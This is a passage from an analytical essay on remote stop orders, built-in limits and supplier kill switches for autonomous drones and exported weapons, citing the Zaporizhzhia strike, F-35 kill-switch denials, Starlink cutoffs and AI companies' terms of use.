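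Ukrainian claims have similar gaps. Hindustan Times reports the defence ministry's statement that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold in 2026, but gives no starting number. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a $150 targeting module, advertises that the module raises hit rates two to five times. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. McAuliffe notes reports that those drones were preprogrammed, which makes it doubtful that they chose their targets. Such accounts can show that a weapon was built and used, but they don't give a failure rate for its safeguards.

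### The case against a compulsory remote stop

Armies have practical reasons, most obviously jamming, to oppose a rule that every autonomous weapon must accept a stop order by radio. If the operator's transmitter is 30 kilometres from the drone and an enemy jammer with the same power and a similar antenna is 1 kilometre away, the jamming arrives 30², or 900, times as strong as the stop order, because signal strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. The margin required on American test ranges, about sixteen times, would be too small to overcome this.

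A stop order has a big advantage over a video picture, though, because it is so short. The transmitter can send it slowly across a wide band of frequencies, and the receiver can add up the energy in each bit. With a band of 10 megahertz and a message speed of 100 bits per second, this improves reception by a factor of

10,000,000 / 100 = 100,000

That is about 110 times what the operator needs to cancel out the jammer's advantage. A 100-bit stop order, including a 64-bit authentication code, would take one second to send. Such an order could get through jamming that prevents the operator from steering the drone, but delivery would still be uncertain because the enemy could respond with a much stronger jammer.

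Armies also worry that an enemy could copy the stop order or extract its secrets from a captured drone. Signed orders that work only once largely solve this, but the captor would still learn which frequencies the receiver uses and could jam them.

The risk of revealing a position depends on who transmits. A drone can listen without sending anything, and the operator needs to transmit only when ordering a stop. A heartbeat exposes the control station far more because the station must keep sending it. If the drone stays silent, however, the operator gets no confirmation and cannot see an attack going wrong. A listen-only receiver would therefore be most useful when the reason to stop comes from a source other than the drone, such as a ceasefire, a mistake found in the mission plan, or friendly troops moving into the area.

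### What limits without a link leave uncovered

Supporters of regulation can reply that limits on time, area and type of target need no communications link. Even Russia accepts part of this approach. McAuliffe writes that Russian officials count deactivation and limits on target types as forms of human control, though they do not insist that a person verify each target. The drones recovered in Ukraine that had no such link cannot receive a deactivation order after launch, which leaves only the limits and built-in expiry.

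A time limit works best on short flights. A drone travelling 20 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour needs 12 minutes, so a 15-minute limit would leave it only three minutes to hunt for another target. A drone that searches a wide area for hours needs a longer limit, which gives it much more time to do harm.

| What happens after launch | What the limits can do |
|---|---|
| The drone drifts towards another district | The area limit stops it, if its position estimate is right |
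| It finds no target and keeps searching | The time limit stops it |
| It hits a building on the way to a permitted target | Nothing |
| It mistakes a water tank for a fuel tank inside the area | Nothing |
| Civilians take shelter beside a permitted target | Nothing |
| A ceasefire begins | Nothing until the time runs out |
| The planner entered the wrong coordinates | The area limit keeps it in the wrong place |

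The Zaporizhzhia strike belongs in the third row. The building stood so close to the petrol station that almost any area large enough to contain the station and the approach to it would also have contained the building. Limiting the target type to propane tanks would not have helped either, because the drone never reached them. A wider safety distance might have prevented the deaths, but only by ruling out the station as a target.

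The area limit also depends on navigation that may fail over a long flight. If the software that matches camera images to stored terrain images makes a mistake, the drone may apply the limit to the wrong neighbourhood. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a system error during an unaccompanied flight of 200 kilometres could make a drone a threat to its own side or to civilians. He expected operators to stay involved for that reason.

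Relying on limits alone puts all the responsibility on decisions made before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the operators at Zaporizhzhia had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim, which makes it hard to prove that they intended the deaths. A remote stop wouldn't fully answer that objection, but it would give commanders a duty to act on what they learn during the flight.

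### Stops held by a supplier or an ally

Sometimes a party other than the army using a weapon can disable it. In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions. In response, Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, proposed an expiry date for exported tanks, missiles and similar weapons in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. After that date, the weapons would work only if they received a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewals would arrive automatically unless, for example, someone had stolen the weapon.

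Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The army that received the weapons could disable them if they were stolen. The supplying country could disable them if its customer misbehaved, although he expected many buyers to choose another supplier. The UN Security Council could also hold the switch, but a single veto would usually block its use.

In an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain argued that a hacker could at most keep a weapon that needs regular renewal running past its expiry date, not disable it. That is true if the hacker forges renewals, but an enemy can disable the weapon by blocking genuine ones. With a 30-day expiry, the enemy would have to keep jamming for weeks, but anyone who captured a tank could also use it for up to 30 days. That period may suit a tank, but it is too long to stop a drone during a half-hour attack.

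He admitted that people often regard physical possession of a device as "game over" for its security, and suggested judging a lock by how much time and effort it takes to break. He also warned that governments might export more weapons because they trusted the switch, and that if captors then learned to bypass it, the result would be worse than having no switch.

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35, the American fighter jet that many allies fly. The Pentagon's F-35 office answered, "There is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025). The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, makes the same denial on its website in *There Is No Kill Switch*. Switzerland called remote blocking impossible, while Belgium's defence chief said more cautiously that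 he had "no indication" of it.

All of them had an interest in calming the dispute, and outsiders cannot search the aircraft's code. But Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, also found no evidence of a switch. They explain that the United States hardly needs one, because most buyers depend on American-controlled spare parts and computer networks. These buyers also need data files about enemy air defences, which American policy does not let them test independently outside the United States. Israel, the exception, negotiated the right to operate its jets outside the main network.

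Experts disagree on how quickly a cut-off would take effect. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that jets without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) said delayed updates could make a whole fleet inoperable. In February 2026 a Dutch defence official, Gijs Tuinman, claimed an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. According to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*, he gave no sign that anyone had tried.

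| What the supplier controls | Effect of withholding or using it |
|---|---|
| A hidden switch | The weapon stops at once |
| Renewal keys | The weapon stops when its current permission expires |
| Connectivity | Functions that need the link stop at once |
| Mission data and software updates | The weapon still works, but becomes easier to defeat |
| Spare parts and maintenance | Fewer and fewer weapons remain usable |

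A supplier can cut off an army's satellite communications, but the army may find another way to connect. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using without authorisation. Hindustan Times reports that Russia then relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

Ukraine also depends on SpaceX. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that their terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, no longer worked above about 160 kilometres per hour, which disrupted fast drones. This account comes from *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a personal newsletter that relays other reports, so the details may be unreliable. SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, said the US military and ultimately the president decide on such limits. Reports disagreed about whether the White House, the Pentagon or Musk had ordered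 this one.

The effect of such a speed limit depends on the drone's design. A drone with a dead-man control would turn back when it exceeded the limit and lost contact. One with terminal guidance might continue to a target its operator had already selected, and a drone that flies without a link would not be affected. Cutting a connection is therefore an unreliable way to stop an attack, and it may also leave the operator unable to stop one.

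AI companies have mostly tried to control military use through their terms of use. When the Pentagon pressed them earlier in 2026 to allow all lawful uses of their models, Anthropic refused to allow two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Hindustan Times. Refusing permission does not by itself give a company the ability to switch a model off. A company can cut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it has no direct way to disable a copy stored on a drone that has no communications link.

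Chip makers can also lose control of their products after resale. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's module is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Nvidia says it cannot track each module after resale, and it had no way to reach those in the drones at Zaporizhzhia.
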